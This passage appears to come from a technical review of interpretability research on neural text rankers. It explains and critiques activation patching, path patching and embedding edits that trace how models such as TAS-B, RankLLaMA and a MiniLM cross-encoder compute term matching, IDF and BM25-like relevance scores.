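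Some of the gain in the keep ablations must come from the MLPs, however, because Perlman and colleagues measured the gain relative to the base model, which has no updates, while every ablated model has the full MLP updates. In Llama 3.1, the MLP updates alone gave about 43% of the total gain. Without the corresponding figure for RankLLaMA, it is impossible to say how much the attention updates in layers 10 to 18 add. The comparison between windows is still sound, because all the ablated models have the same MLPs.

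Random passages also make the task easy because most of them share few words with the query, so almost any kind of matching puts the relevant passage first. Layers that help a ranker choose between passages on the same topic could therefore look unimportant in this test.

### Attention to rare words and to the query

Perlman and colleagues next asked whether these layers had learned attention patterns that resemble classical features. In RankLLaMA, the first token absorbs a large share of each head's attention whatever the input is, so they left it out. Their normalised feature attention is

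$$N_f = \frac{\sum_{(j,i)\in P_f} a_{ji}}{\sum_j \sum_{i>0} a_{ji}}$$

where $a_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, the first token is $i=0$, and $P_f$ is the set of token pairs with feature $f$, without pairs in which token $i$ is the first. If every token gave 0.80 to the first token, 0.05 to tokens with the feature and 0.15 to the rest, $N_f$ would be $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$.

This was computed for three features, before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs. Lexical matching covers pairs of tokens from identical words, and rarity sensitivity covers attention to rare words. Document-query interaction covers passage tokens that attend to query tokens, which is the only direction possible in RankLLaMA.

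Fine-tuning increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19 and reduced it from layer 20 on. It also increased attention from passage to query in layers 8 to 22. Attention to identical words mostly fell, especially from layer 11 on. Perlman and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the windows with the largest increases in attention were also those whose updates mattered most for NDCG. For the omit ablations, a negative correlation means that NDCG dropped further where attention to the feature had grown more.

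| Feature | Keep | Omit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarity sensitivity | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| Document-query interaction | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| Lexical matching | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| Passage tokens attending to identical query words | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Rare passage words attending to identical query words | 0.88 | −0.94 |

The weak result for lexical matching is poor evidence on whether RankLLaMA matches words, because the measure also counts a token's attention to itself and to repeated words inside the passage. The fourth row counts only matches between passage and query, as a classical ranker does, and the correlation there is as high as for rarity.

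"Rare" is a misleading label for the strongest of the three basic features. Perlman and colleagues set the threshold at about the IDF of the 180th most frequent word, to exclude words such as "the" and "of". Nearly every other word counts as rare, including both "bird" and "heron". The correlation of 0.92 therefore concerns attention to content words, and doesn't show that RankLLaMA gives "heron" more weight than "bird", as IDF would. Choi and colleagues used exact IDF values, so their results are better evidence that a model encodes degrees of rarity, though they studied a different kind of model.

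The correlations also rest on less data than they seem to. A network of 32 layers has 27 windows of six layers, but neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, and only five windows fit without overlapping. Any two quantities that change smoothly and peak in the middle of the network will correlate strongly across these windows. With windows of three layers, the keep correlations fall to 0.79 for rarity, 0.61 for document-query interaction and 0.06 for lexical matching.

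All 1,000 pairs were relevant, so the attention changes don't show whether the heads behave differently on non-relevant passages, a comparison Vast and colleagues made for BERT. The ablations also don't test the attention patterns directly. Restoring a layer's base weights undoes changes to both where its heads attend and what they copy, so the loss of NDCG could come from either. Restoring only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determine the attention pattern, would help separate the two.

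## Interventions that locate term matching and relevance

Undoing the LoRA updates in six layers of RankLLaMA shows that something in those layers matters but doesn't identify it. Activation patching is more precise because it copies single activations between two inputs that differ in a known way and measures how much the score changes.

### One word added to a passage

For the query "heron bird nest", a tester makes two versions of the passage from the worked example, "A heron guards its nest while another heron hunts nearby". One version adds a third "heron" at the end, and the other adds the filler word "a". The filler keeps the two versions the same length, so every token has a counterpart in the same position. If the ranker obeys TFC1, it scores the version with the extra "heron" higher.

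The method then needs three runs:

1. Run the ranker on the "heron" version and store its activations and score.
2. Run it on the filler version and record the score.
3. Run it on the filler version again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored value from the first run. The rest of the network computes as usual.

The effect of the patch is the share of the score difference that it restores:

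$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{heron}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

If the filler version scores 100, the "heron" version 102 and the patched run 101.5, the effect is 0.75. The tester repeats the patched run for each head, or for each layer and token position, to find where the difference arises.

Unlike a probe, a patch tests whether the ranker uses the information, because the score changes only if later computation depends on the patched activation. Which feature the patch isolates depends on how the two inputs differ. The two versions above differ only in how often "heron" occurs. If the original passage did not mention herons at all, adding the word would also raise query term coverage, and the patch could not separate term frequency from coverage.

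### Repeated words in TAS-B

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) adapted this method to retrieval in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a dual encoder with six layers of 12 attention heads each. TAS-B scores a passage by taking the dot product of the passage's [CLS] vector and the query's.

The researchers began with about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, retrieved 100 passages for each, and added a query term to the end of every passage. They kept the 100 queries with the largest score changes, which gives about 10,000 pairs. Large changes are easier to trace, but these queries are only 1.5% of the total and are not typical.

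They first patched the vectors of individual tokens at the start of each layer. In the early layers, the effect came from the added word and its earlier occurrences. In layers 4 and 5, counting from zero, it shifted to [CLS]. The information had to reach [CLS] eventually because the score depends only on that token.

Patching whole attention layers or MLPs had no clear effect, but patching four individual heads did (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8, written as layer.head). Patching these heads restored the full score difference or more in the top-ranked 10% of each query's passages, but almost none of it in the bottom 10%. Ranking performance also fell significantly when Chen and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero or to their average.

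In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to other occurrences of itself. Chen and colleagues suggest, without having tested the connection, that these heads pass a term-frequency signal to heads 2.3 and 3.8, which combine it with other information about the passage.

TAS-B encodes each passage separately from the query, so these heads can't count matches between the two. They can only detect that the passage repeats a word and make that word more prominent in the passage vector, which is later compared with the query vector by dot product. The encoded feature is therefore repetition within the passage, which amounts to term frequency if the repeated word is also in the query.

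Chen and colleagues infer from the weak effect in low-ranked passages that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. The weak effect may have a simpler cause. Low-ranked passages probably contain the chosen word less often, and a head that detects repetition has nothing to detect if the added word is the only occurrence.

### Replications and other axioms

Two replications tested the same model. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) used the original dataset and found the same four attention heads. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (Van Marken and Petcu, 2025) found that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place, and that head 3.8 no longer stood out once this was corrected.

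| Change to the passage | Heads that stand out in TAS-B |
| --- | --- |
| Query term at the end, original code | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 |
| Query term at the end, corrected code | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Query term at the start, corrected code | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, with negative effects |
| Query term in Spanish or Chinese passages | none |
| Many words that are not in the query | none with comparable effects |
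| One more copy after several copies | 0.9 and 1.6 mostly positive, 1.0 and 1.9 negative |

The negative effects are the most important of these results. Adding a third "heron" raises the term frequency to 3 whether it goes at the start or the end of the passage, so a head that only counted occurrences would have the same effect in both cases. These heads therefore respond to some combination of repetition and position, and calling them "term-frequency heads" overstates what they do.

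The Spanish and Chinese passages came from a translated version of MS MARCO. At the token level, the effect moved from the added word to [CLS], much as in English, but no single head mattered much. Savolainen and colleagues point out that TAS-B was pretrained in English. The result therefore shows how an English model handles foreign text, and a ranker trained on Spanish might well have individual heads that matter.

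Savolainen and colleagues also tested LNC1, the axiom that adding a non-query word should not raise the score. A single extra word did not lower scores consistently, so they doubled the length of each passage by adding copies of "guantanamo" and compared the result with a version that had padding tokens instead. Only intervening on [CLS] in the later layers had any effect. They conclude that TAS-B stores document length there, but a passage that is half "guantanamo" has a different topic as well as a different length. Any feature that affects the score must eventually show up at [CLS], so finding it there is weak evidence of how the model computes it.

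Van Marken and Petcu tested TFC2, which requires each further occurrence of a query term to add less to the score than the one before. They compared passages containing $K$ added copies of a query term with passages containing $K+1$, for $K$ from 1 to 10. In preliminary tests with up to 50 copies, the gain in score fell below 0.5% once there were more than ten, so the scores level off much as BM25's do.

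Their evidence that particular heads produce this saturation is weaker. For $K$ up to 5, the absolute effects of two pairs of heads rise roughly with the logarithm of $K$ (R² of 0.98 and 0.92), but each fit has two parameters and only five points. The effects are also shares of the difference between the $K$ and $K+1$ scores, so they can rise simply because that difference shrinks.

### MechIR

In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a public Python package that creates pairs of texts and patches activations in both dual encoders and cross-encoders. To demonstrate it, they added query terms to 1,000 texts sampled from the 2019 and 2020 TREC collections. They chose the term at random in one condition, to test TFC1, and chose the term with the highest IDF in the other, to test TDC, the axiom that favours matches on rarer terms.

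In the cross-encoder, several heads, mostly in the final layers, responded consistently to the added term, and slightly more strongly if the term was rare. In the dual encoder, no head had a strong effect, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the lack of interaction between query and passage. TAS-B, however, had four strong heads. The difference may be because Parry and colleagues did not restrict their sample to queries with large score changes.

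### LLMs that judge relevance from a prompt

*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025) applies patching to general-purpose LLMs with no ranking training. Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. The model answers "yes" or "no" to a pointwise prompt, which asks whether a passage answers a query, and to a pairwise prompt, which asks whether the first of two passages is more relevant than the second.

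They replaced the whole relevant passage with a non-relevant one that BM25 had retrieved for the same query, after cutting both to the same length. They did not use minimal pairs, because changing a few words rarely makes a relevant passage irrelevant. In the pairwise prompt, they swapped the order of the two passages. The measure has the same form as before, but uses the difference between the logits (the model's raw output scores) for "yes" and "no" in place of the score. They used 100 MS MARCO queries and repeated the main experiment on 100 queries from Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset.

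The effects moved through the network in three stages:

- In the early layers, the passage and query positions mattered most. Patching the first layer's MLP outputs at the passage positions had an effect of 0.64 for pairwise prompts.
- In the middle layers, the positions of the instruction became important.
- From about layer 15 onwards, the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching the attention output at that position in layer 15 had an effect of 0.35 for pointwise prompts.

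The first stage is less informative than it looks, because a large effect is expected there. An MLP in the first layer works on vectors that still mostly represent individual words, so replacing its output at every passage position is nearly the same as replacing the passage itself.

The heads with the largest effects at the last token were L15H4 (layer 15, head 4) and L31H1. When Liu and colleagues translated the output of L31H1 directly into vocabulary scores, "yes" or "no" consistently ranked first, so this head appears to produce the answer. Heads L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2 appear to compare the query with the passage. The passage comes first in the prompt, so query tokens can attend to it. Patching only the attention from query tokens to the passage had effects similar to patching the heads' full outputs, but even the largest effect was only about 0.1.

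To check that the heads matter, Liu and colleagues replaced their outputs with average values. They tested relevance judgements on 100 relevant and 100 non-relevant passages and used the 2019 TREC queries to test reranking of BM25's top 20. The results for pointwise prompts were:

| Heads replaced | F1 for relevance | NDCG@10 for reranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
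| Top 20 at passage positions | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at query positions | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at instruction positions | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four groups of 20 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. With all four groups replaced, the model judged relevance no better than chance, and its reranking was no better than BM25's original order, which also scored 0.51. Both tasks therefore need these heads, which make up fewer than a tenth of the total. The last-token heads account for most of the drop in performance, but some of them may be needed for any yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues do not report testing the model on questions unrelated to relevance.

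The same three stages appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. None of them corresponds to a named classical feature. Replacing a whole passage changes its term frequencies, coverage, BM25 score and meaning at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused an effect. The query-to-passage heads come closest to term matching, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether these heads attend to identical words. Vast and colleagues did check this for BERT cross-encoders.

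### Signals that are not classical features

An LLM ranker's scores can also depend on factors that no classical formula measures, such as the role that the prompt assigns to the model. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was, for example, a "capable" or an "unreliable" search assistant. NDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC queries ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 across different negative wordings. Using patching, they traced the signal from the role tokens through the instruction to the last token. Patching the query or passage positions had almost no effect, so the role seems to change how the model answers more than how it processes the texts.

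In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) tested five dual encoders, including TAS-B, on 118 queries for which gender should not matter. Each query has a relevant and a non-relevant passage, both in female, male and neutral versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", one passage calls nursing a great career choice for "women", "men" or "you". The models tended to score gendered versions lower than neutral ones, and female versions lower than male ones.

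The difference is already present in the gendered words' input embeddings. From there, it reaches the final vector mainly through a few heads in the last two layers. In the models based on DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, these are heads 4.1, 4.5, 4.10, 5.3 and 5.11. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff found these heads with path patching, which follows an effect along chosen routes. None of them is among the repetition heads in TAS-B, partly because the patching started from components that contribute directly to the final vector, and the repetition heads are in earlier layers and act through later ones.

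Replacing the late heads' outputs with averages reduced the score differences between versions, except in some of the pairs with the largest differences. In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The heads also attend more to query-matching words in relevant passages than in non-relevant ones. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff conclude that the same heads carry both gender and term-matching signals. As in TAS-B's earlier layers, the heads have no access to the query, so they probably select the passage's important words, and the matching happens in the dot product.

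This overlap makes the bias hard to remove. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff added the average difference between male and female versions to the activations, at various strengths and in both directions. At the embeddings, this shrank the score gap in either direction, perhaps only because it added noise. At the late heads, it shifted the preference towards the female or the male version as intended, but it could also alter term matching.

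### Artificial text and small score differences

Training data for rankers rarely contains text like an extra "heron" after the end of a sentence. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff report that inserting terms in more natural contexts did not significantly change their qualitative findings, but they also show that scores for five queries fell, on average, as the inserted term moved towards the end of the passage. Repeating the term makes the text even less natural. Van Marken and Petcu found that one more copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs at $K=1$ and in 39% at $K=10$. They excluded these pairs, so their results cover only cases where the model satisfies TFC1.

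Besides adding words, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff tried replacing every occurrence of a query term with a filler, and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu later found that this had changed only 1,029 passages, about 10% of the total. The other 90% were identical in both versions, so there was no score difference to restore.

Even a small difference is a problem, because it is the denominator of the effect. If the two versions score 100 and 100.01, a patch that moves the score by 0.05 has an effect of 5, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. The gender study uses a measure that reduces their weight. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the lower and higher scores, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff compute

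$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_1}{\sqrt{1 + (s_2 - s_1)^2}}$$

A patch that fully restores the difference then has an effect of 0.995 if the difference is 10, but 0.0995 if it is 0.1. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and ways of altering the input can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

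### Backup components

Patching and knock-outs can also miss components whose effect depends on the rest of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switch off an attention layer in a language model, later layers can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds this compensation in models of many sizes and families, though it is usually incomplete. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar compensation explains why F1 fell by only 0.01 when they replaced the top 20 heads at the passage positions. They did not test this explanation, and those heads may instead matter little.

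The direction of patching affects what a researcher can find. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions in GPT-2 on a task in which the model must notice which of two names a sentence repeats. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the normal one ranked four backup heads between 15th and 128th. Copying from the normal prompt into the altered one ranked them between 4th and 12th, but missed eight of nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name, because their effect depends on other heads that are inactive in the altered prompt.

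The ranker studies copy from the higher-scoring input into the lower-scoring one, which corresponds to the direction that missed those eight heads. This is probably a minor problem for TAS-B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two directions nearly agree when the inputs are very similar. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a task where the inputs differ by one word. On tasks with larger changes, it was about 0.5 in GPT-2 small and as low as 0.10 in a larger version. Liu and colleagues replaced entire passages, so they are more likely to have missed heads that matter only in combination with others.

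Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that damage does not switch on apparent backups. They varied the strength of a key signal in four LLMs that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it even in the undamaged model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like a repair. If rankers contain similar components, a small drop after knocking out heads does not prove that those heads contributed little, because the knock-out also weakens whatever was opposing them.

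## A BM25-like computation traced in a small cross-encoder

The patching studies of TAS-B and general-purpose LLMs identified important heads and layers, but did not trace a signal all the way from the input words to the relevance score. Lu and colleagues did this for ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a cross-encoder with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They conclude that the model computes a semantic variant of BM25, in which words with similar meanings count as partial matches.

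### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's whole effect on the score, whichever later components the effect passes through. Path patching measures only what one component, the sender, passes directly to another, the receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original passage and store every activation.
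2. Do the same for the passage with an added word.
3. Run the original passage again, but give the sender its activation from run 2. Hold everything else at its value from run 1, except the receiver, and store the value that the receiver now takes.
4. Run the original passage once more, insert the receiver's stored value and let everything after it compute as usual. The change in the score is the effect of the path.

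Suppose patching head A restores 60% of a score difference. Path patching might show that 40 of those 60 percentage points travel through head B and 20 through head C, a split that activation patching of A alone cannot reveal.

Lu and colleagues searched backwards from the final score. They first took the score as the receiver and looked for the heads that affect it directly. They then took those heads as the receivers and repeated the search until they reached the word embeddings.

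In run 3, *Interpretability in the Wild* freezes only the attention heads and recomputes the MLPs, so the measured effect includes signals that reach the receiver through an MLP. Lu and colleagues describe freezing all other activations in this run, and they did not analyse the MLPs. They may therefore have missed signals that an MLP transforms between two heads.

### A set of passages for each part of BM25

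Lu and colleagues matched each part of BM25 to a retrieval axiom and a way of changing passages. They started from the roughly 10,000 MS MARCO pairs that Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff had built to study TAS-B.

| Part of BM25 | Axiom | Change to the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term frequency | TFC1 | Append a query term |
| Term frequency, extended to meaning | STMC1 | Append a word similar in meaning to a query term |
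| Saturation ($k_1$) | TFC2 | Write five sentences with a pronoun in place of the term, then restore the term one sentence at a time |
| Document length ($b$) | LNC1 | Append more and more sentences that belong to an unrelated query |
| IDF | TDC | None (they edited the embedding matrix instead) |

For a passage about Quebec, the first change appends "Quebec" and the second appends "Toronto". GPT-4o proposed 20 similar words for each query term, and Lu and colleagues kept the one whose embedding was closest to the term's. They say in the first version of the study that these embeddings came from the cross-encoder itself. If so, the test words are the candidates that the model already represents as most like the query term, and it is not surprising if it treats them as matches. Synonyms that the model represents poorly would be a harder test.

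### The heads that feed [CLS]

Using 2,000 random pairs, Lu and colleagues found that heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, all in layer 10 (counting from zero), had the largest direct effects on the score. Exact and similar words act through the same heads, since the effects of all heads correlate at 0.99 between the two conditions, but exact matches change the score more.

In these four heads, [CLS] attends to the query tokens with weights that depend on how rare the words are. For each head, the first version of the study reports the correlation between the attention weights and IDF, and the attention-weighted average IDF of the query tokens.

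| Head | Correlation with IDF | Average IDF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.1 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| 10.4 | 0.78 | 2.17 |
| 10.7 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| 10.10 | 0.21 | 1.46 |

Lu and colleagues describe head 10.10 as focusing on common words. But a head that consistently did so would correlate negatively with IDF, so 10.10 may instead depend little on IDF.

Because [CLS] reads from the query tokens, information about the passage has to reach those tokens first. Lu and colleagues treated the four heads as receivers and found two groups of senders. The first group, heads 8.10 and 9.11, moves information between query tokens. In both heads, every query token attends mainly to one or two of the rarer query words, and the correlations with IDF are 0.78 and 0.83. For the query "heron bird nest", the vectors of "bird" and "nest" would also carry information about whether the passage mentions a heron. BM25 has no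 equivalent step, because it scores each term separately and adds the scores.

The second group consists of 13 matching heads, with at least one in every layer from 0 to 8. Among them are 4.9 and 7.9, the clearest exact-matching heads that Vast and colleagues found in MiniLM. The 13 heads supply the other two groups with information about which query words have a match in the passage.

### Soft term frequency

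In a matching head, a token attends most to copies of itself and somewhat less to related words. The correlation between attention weights and the similarity of the two tokens averages 0.50 in the matching heads and 0.13 in the other heads. For query token $q_i$ and head $h$, the matching score is the total attention that the token gives to the passage:

$$\text{MS}_h(q_i,d) = \sum_j a_h(q_i,d_j)$$

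Lu and colleagues treat this as a soft term frequency. In the heron passage, the query word "bird" has a term frequency of zero. But if an attention head gives a weight of 0.15 to each of the two occurrences of "heron" and almost no weight to the other words, the soft term frequency of "bird" is about 0.3.

The matching heads take their input mainly from the word embeddings. Path patching showed little influence from earlier attention layers or MLPs, even on the heads in layers 7 and 8. The heads therefore respond mostly to similarity between words out of context, so a nest of tables might match the query about as well as a heron's nest. This agrees with Vast and colleagues' finding that MiniLM still ranks far better than chance when passage tokens cannot exchange information.

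To test whether the model's scores depend on the matching heads, Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 13 with averages. The mean score fell from 5.15 to −4.39 for passages with an added query term, and from −2.00 to −4.61 for passages with an added similar word. If a sigmoid function converts these scores to probabilities of relevance, they fell from 99% to 1% and from 12% to 1%, respectively. Evidently, the model has no other heads that can compensate. In GPT-2, by contrast, disabling the three main heads for the name task lowered the measured output by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

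Lu and colleagues do not report what happens when they replace 13 other heads, so part of the drop could come from the damage of replacing any 13 heads. But Vast and colleagues, using a gradient method, independently ranked many of the same heads as the most important in MiniLM. The seven-point gap between the average starting scores of the two sets of passages is harder to explain, because the passages differ by only one appended word if both sets come from the same originals.

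### Saturation and document length

When the term replaces pronouns one sentence at a time, most matching heads respond strongly to its first occurrence and much less to later ones. In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues patched only the matching heads, and the signal from most of them kept growing with each repetition. This means the heads encode more than whether a word occurs.

The levelling off follows from the softmax. Suppose that a passage has $c$ copies of a query word, that each copy has an exponentiated attention score of $m$, and that the scores of all other tokens add up to $r$. The total attention on the copies is

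$$\frac{c\,m}{c\,m + r} = \frac{c}{c + r/m}$$

Apart from a constant factor, BM25's saturation has the same form, with $k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)$ in place of $r/m$.

One, two and three copies receive total weights of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60 if $r/m = 2$. Any head that attends to repeated words will show this saturation, unless the repetitions greatly change the tokens' vectors. It is therefore not evidence that ranking training taught the model a saturation rule.

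The same formula predicts that extra text will increase $r$ and so lower the weight on the matching words, as BM25's length correction does. Length is the part of BM25 with the weakest support in this study, and the published paper contradicts itself on it. The main text says that attention falls as irrelevant sentences accumulate, while the appendix and its chart report that attention to passage tokens rises, whether or not they match the query, even as the relevance score falls. Lu and colleagues suggest that the heads mix several signals, which the model has learned to separate. If the appendix is right, the matching score moves in the wrong direction for a length correction, and some other part of the model must lower the relevance score.

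### IDF in the embedding matrix

Choi and colleagues had shown that a probe can predict IDF from BERT's embeddings, but not that a ranker uses this information. Lu and colleagues tested this by editing the embedding matrix. They first split the matrix into a sum of simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_E = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ has one number for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, each $v_i$ is a direction in the embedding space, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the part. The numbers in the largest part, which Lu and colleagues call $U_0$, have a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO. The minus sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

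Squaring the correlation gives 0.51, so this one direction accounts for about half of the variation in IDF. Choi and colleagues' probe predicted IDF much more accurately by using all of BERT's embedding dimensions. The models and measures differ, but other directions in MiniLM probably also hold some IDF information.

Multiplying a token's value in $U_0$ by a factor $s$ and rebuilding the matrix changes that token's embedding $e_t$ to

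$$e_t' = e_t + (s-1)\,\sigma_0\,U_0(t)\,v_0$$

The edit moves one word's vector along one direction and leaves all other words unchanged. For a query such as "computer science department number", Lu and colleagues made two artificial passages, one repeating "computer" three times and the other repeating "science". When they edited the vector for "computer" to raise its IDF, the score of the "computer" passage rose more than that of the "science" passage. Lowering the IDF had the opposite effect. The changes mostly grew with the size of the edit, with a few small reversals.

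The edit also changed attention where expected under the proposed mechanism. Raising a word's IDF increased the attention from [CLS] to that word in head 10.1, and lowering it reduced that attention. This is much better evidence that the model uses IDF than a probe would provide.

An edit changes "computer" in both the query and the passage, which may make the copies more alike and the matching heads respond more strongly. In the unedited model, term frequency and IDF seem separate, since matching scores correlate with $U_0$ at only 0.14 and the matching heads have almost no influence on where the layer-10 heads attend. But neither result shows whether an edit changes matching.

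The other complication is the size of the edits, with factors of up to 40. BERT-type models normalise each token's vector before the first layer. After a very large edit, the normalised vector lies almost entirely along $v_0$ and loses most of the information that identifies the word.

To test a proposed application, Lu and colleagues inserted offensive words into passages and collected 17,537 cases in which the insertion clearly raised the score. After they reduced the words' importance with a factor of 1,200, the altered passage ranked below the clean one in 80% of cases, and NDCG fell by only 1.4%. The method works, but an edit that large probably erased the word, so the result is weak evidence about IDF in particular.

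In another preliminary experiment, they set the model's IDF values to match NFCorpus, a nutrition dataset, before fine-tuning on it. This gave the highest NDCG@1 of four training methods across three random seeds. Choi and colleagues had found no gain from making IDF easier to decode in BERT's upper layers, but they changed a different part of the network.

### Rebuilding the score from the parts

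If the layer-10 heads combine soft term frequency and IDF as BM25 does, a simple formula should predict the model's scores. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression with three kinds of input for each query token. Written out with its coefficients, it is

$$\hat{s}(q,d) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\beta_i\bigl(-U_0(q_i)\bigr) + \gamma_i\,\text{MS}(q_i,d) + \delta_i\bigl(-U_0(q_i)\bigr)\,\text{MS}(q_i,d)\Bigr]$$

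where $\text{MS}(q_i,d) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\text{MS}_k(q_i,d)$ is a weighted sum of the matching scores from the 13 heads. The last term in the brackets, IDF times soft term frequency, is the one that resembles BM25.

On the MS MARCO pairs, with queries limited to five tokens, the regression's predictions correlated with the cross-encoder's scores at 0.82, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with tuned parameters. The 0.82 may overstate the regression's accuracy, because this dataset has only about 100 queries. If Lu and colleagues split the pairs at random, nearly every test query also appeared in training. The $U_0$ values are the same for all of a query's passages, so the regression could use them to fit each query's average score.

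A second test used 278,194 query-passage pairs from 12 BEIR datasets, taking the ten passages that BM25 ranked highest for each query. Lu and colleagues fitted new regressions for this test rather than reusing the one from MS MARCO. They fitted them on 80% of the BEIR data, separately for each query length from 1 to 22 tokens, and tested them on the rest. (They mention 22 regressions but only 19 groups with enough data.) The test therefore shows that the same components predict scores in other domains, but not that a single formula works across domains.

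| | Reconstruction | BM25 | Random features | Cross-encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores, median | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with the cross-encoder, median | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with the cross-encoder, mean | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 1 |
| NDCG@10, mean | 0.451 | 0.527 | 0.350 | 0.510 |

The rank correlations are the most convincing of these results because they compare the order of the passages, which a regression cannot predict just by learning that some queries have higher scores than others. The reconstruction reproduces much of the cross-encoder's order and clearly more than BM25 does.

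However, the comparison with BM25 is uneven because the regression's coefficients were fitted to the cross-encoder's scores, while BM25 is a fixed formula with at most two tuned parameters. If each head has its own weight for each query token, the regression needs about 135 coefficients for a five-token query. A fairer comparison would use an equally flexible regression that predicts the same scores from exact term frequencies, IDFs and passage lengths. The gap between that regression and the reconstruction would measure how much the soft matches add.

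### What the 88% means

Lu and colleagues report that the reconstruction reaches 88.4% of the cross-encoder's NDCG. Regressions on random features, which contain no information about the passages, reach 69% by the same calculation. NDCG@10 covers the whole list of ten candidates, so even a random order scores well above zero. It averages 0.45 if exactly one passage is relevant. On a scale where random features score 0 and the cross-encoder scores 100, the reconstruction scores 63.

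The median NDCG is 0.50 for the cross-encoder, 0.43 for the reconstruction and 0.36 for random features. These are the values for a query whose only relevant passage is ranked third, fourth and sixth, respectively.

BM25 ranked better than both the reconstruction and the cross-encoder, but its order matches the cross-encoder's much less closely than the reconstruction's does. A high NDCG is therefore not evidence that a formula works like the cross-encoder. The 88% does not measure how much of the mechanism Lu and colleagues have explained.

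### How much the circuit explains

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, describe a more direct test. They leave the paths in the proposed circuit unchanged and feed all other paths activations from a different input. If the circuit is complete, the output should stay the same. They applied the test to a standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the account explained only 28% of these heads' effect. Adding further paths raised this to 49%.

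Lu and colleagues show by ablation that the model needs the matching heads, but they do not report testing whether the 19 heads in the circuit are enough to produce its scores.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also note that a circuit is a claim about a particular dataset, since components can behave differently on other inputs. Adding one word to a passage mainly reveals heads that respond to single words. Head 9.2, which Vast and colleagues found matching different tokens late in MiniLM, is not among the 13 heads. Heads 3.8 and 9.9, which respond more to passages that are not relevant, are also not included. If MiniLM relies partly on signs of non-relevance, as Vast and colleagues suspect, the BM25-like circuit is only one part of how it scores passages.

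Calling the circuit BM25 also claims more than the data support. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas, such as TF*IDF, rely on similar statistics. They do not report a regression without the product of IDF and soft term frequency, which would show whether the model needs that product. They also do not report the fitted coefficients, which could show whether the regression treats all query terms alike, as BM25 does. The data best support describing the computation as a weighted count of soft matches, in which rarer query words count more.

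### Why a BM25 probe can fail

Chowdhury and colleagues could not decode BM25 from RankLLaMA. At first sight, this contradicts the circuit in MiniLM, but the two results are compatible.

RankLLaMA could not contain the same circuit as MiniLM, which collects its matches in the query tokens. RankLLaMA's query tokens cannot attend to the passage that follows them, so it has to collect matches in the passage tokens or the final token.

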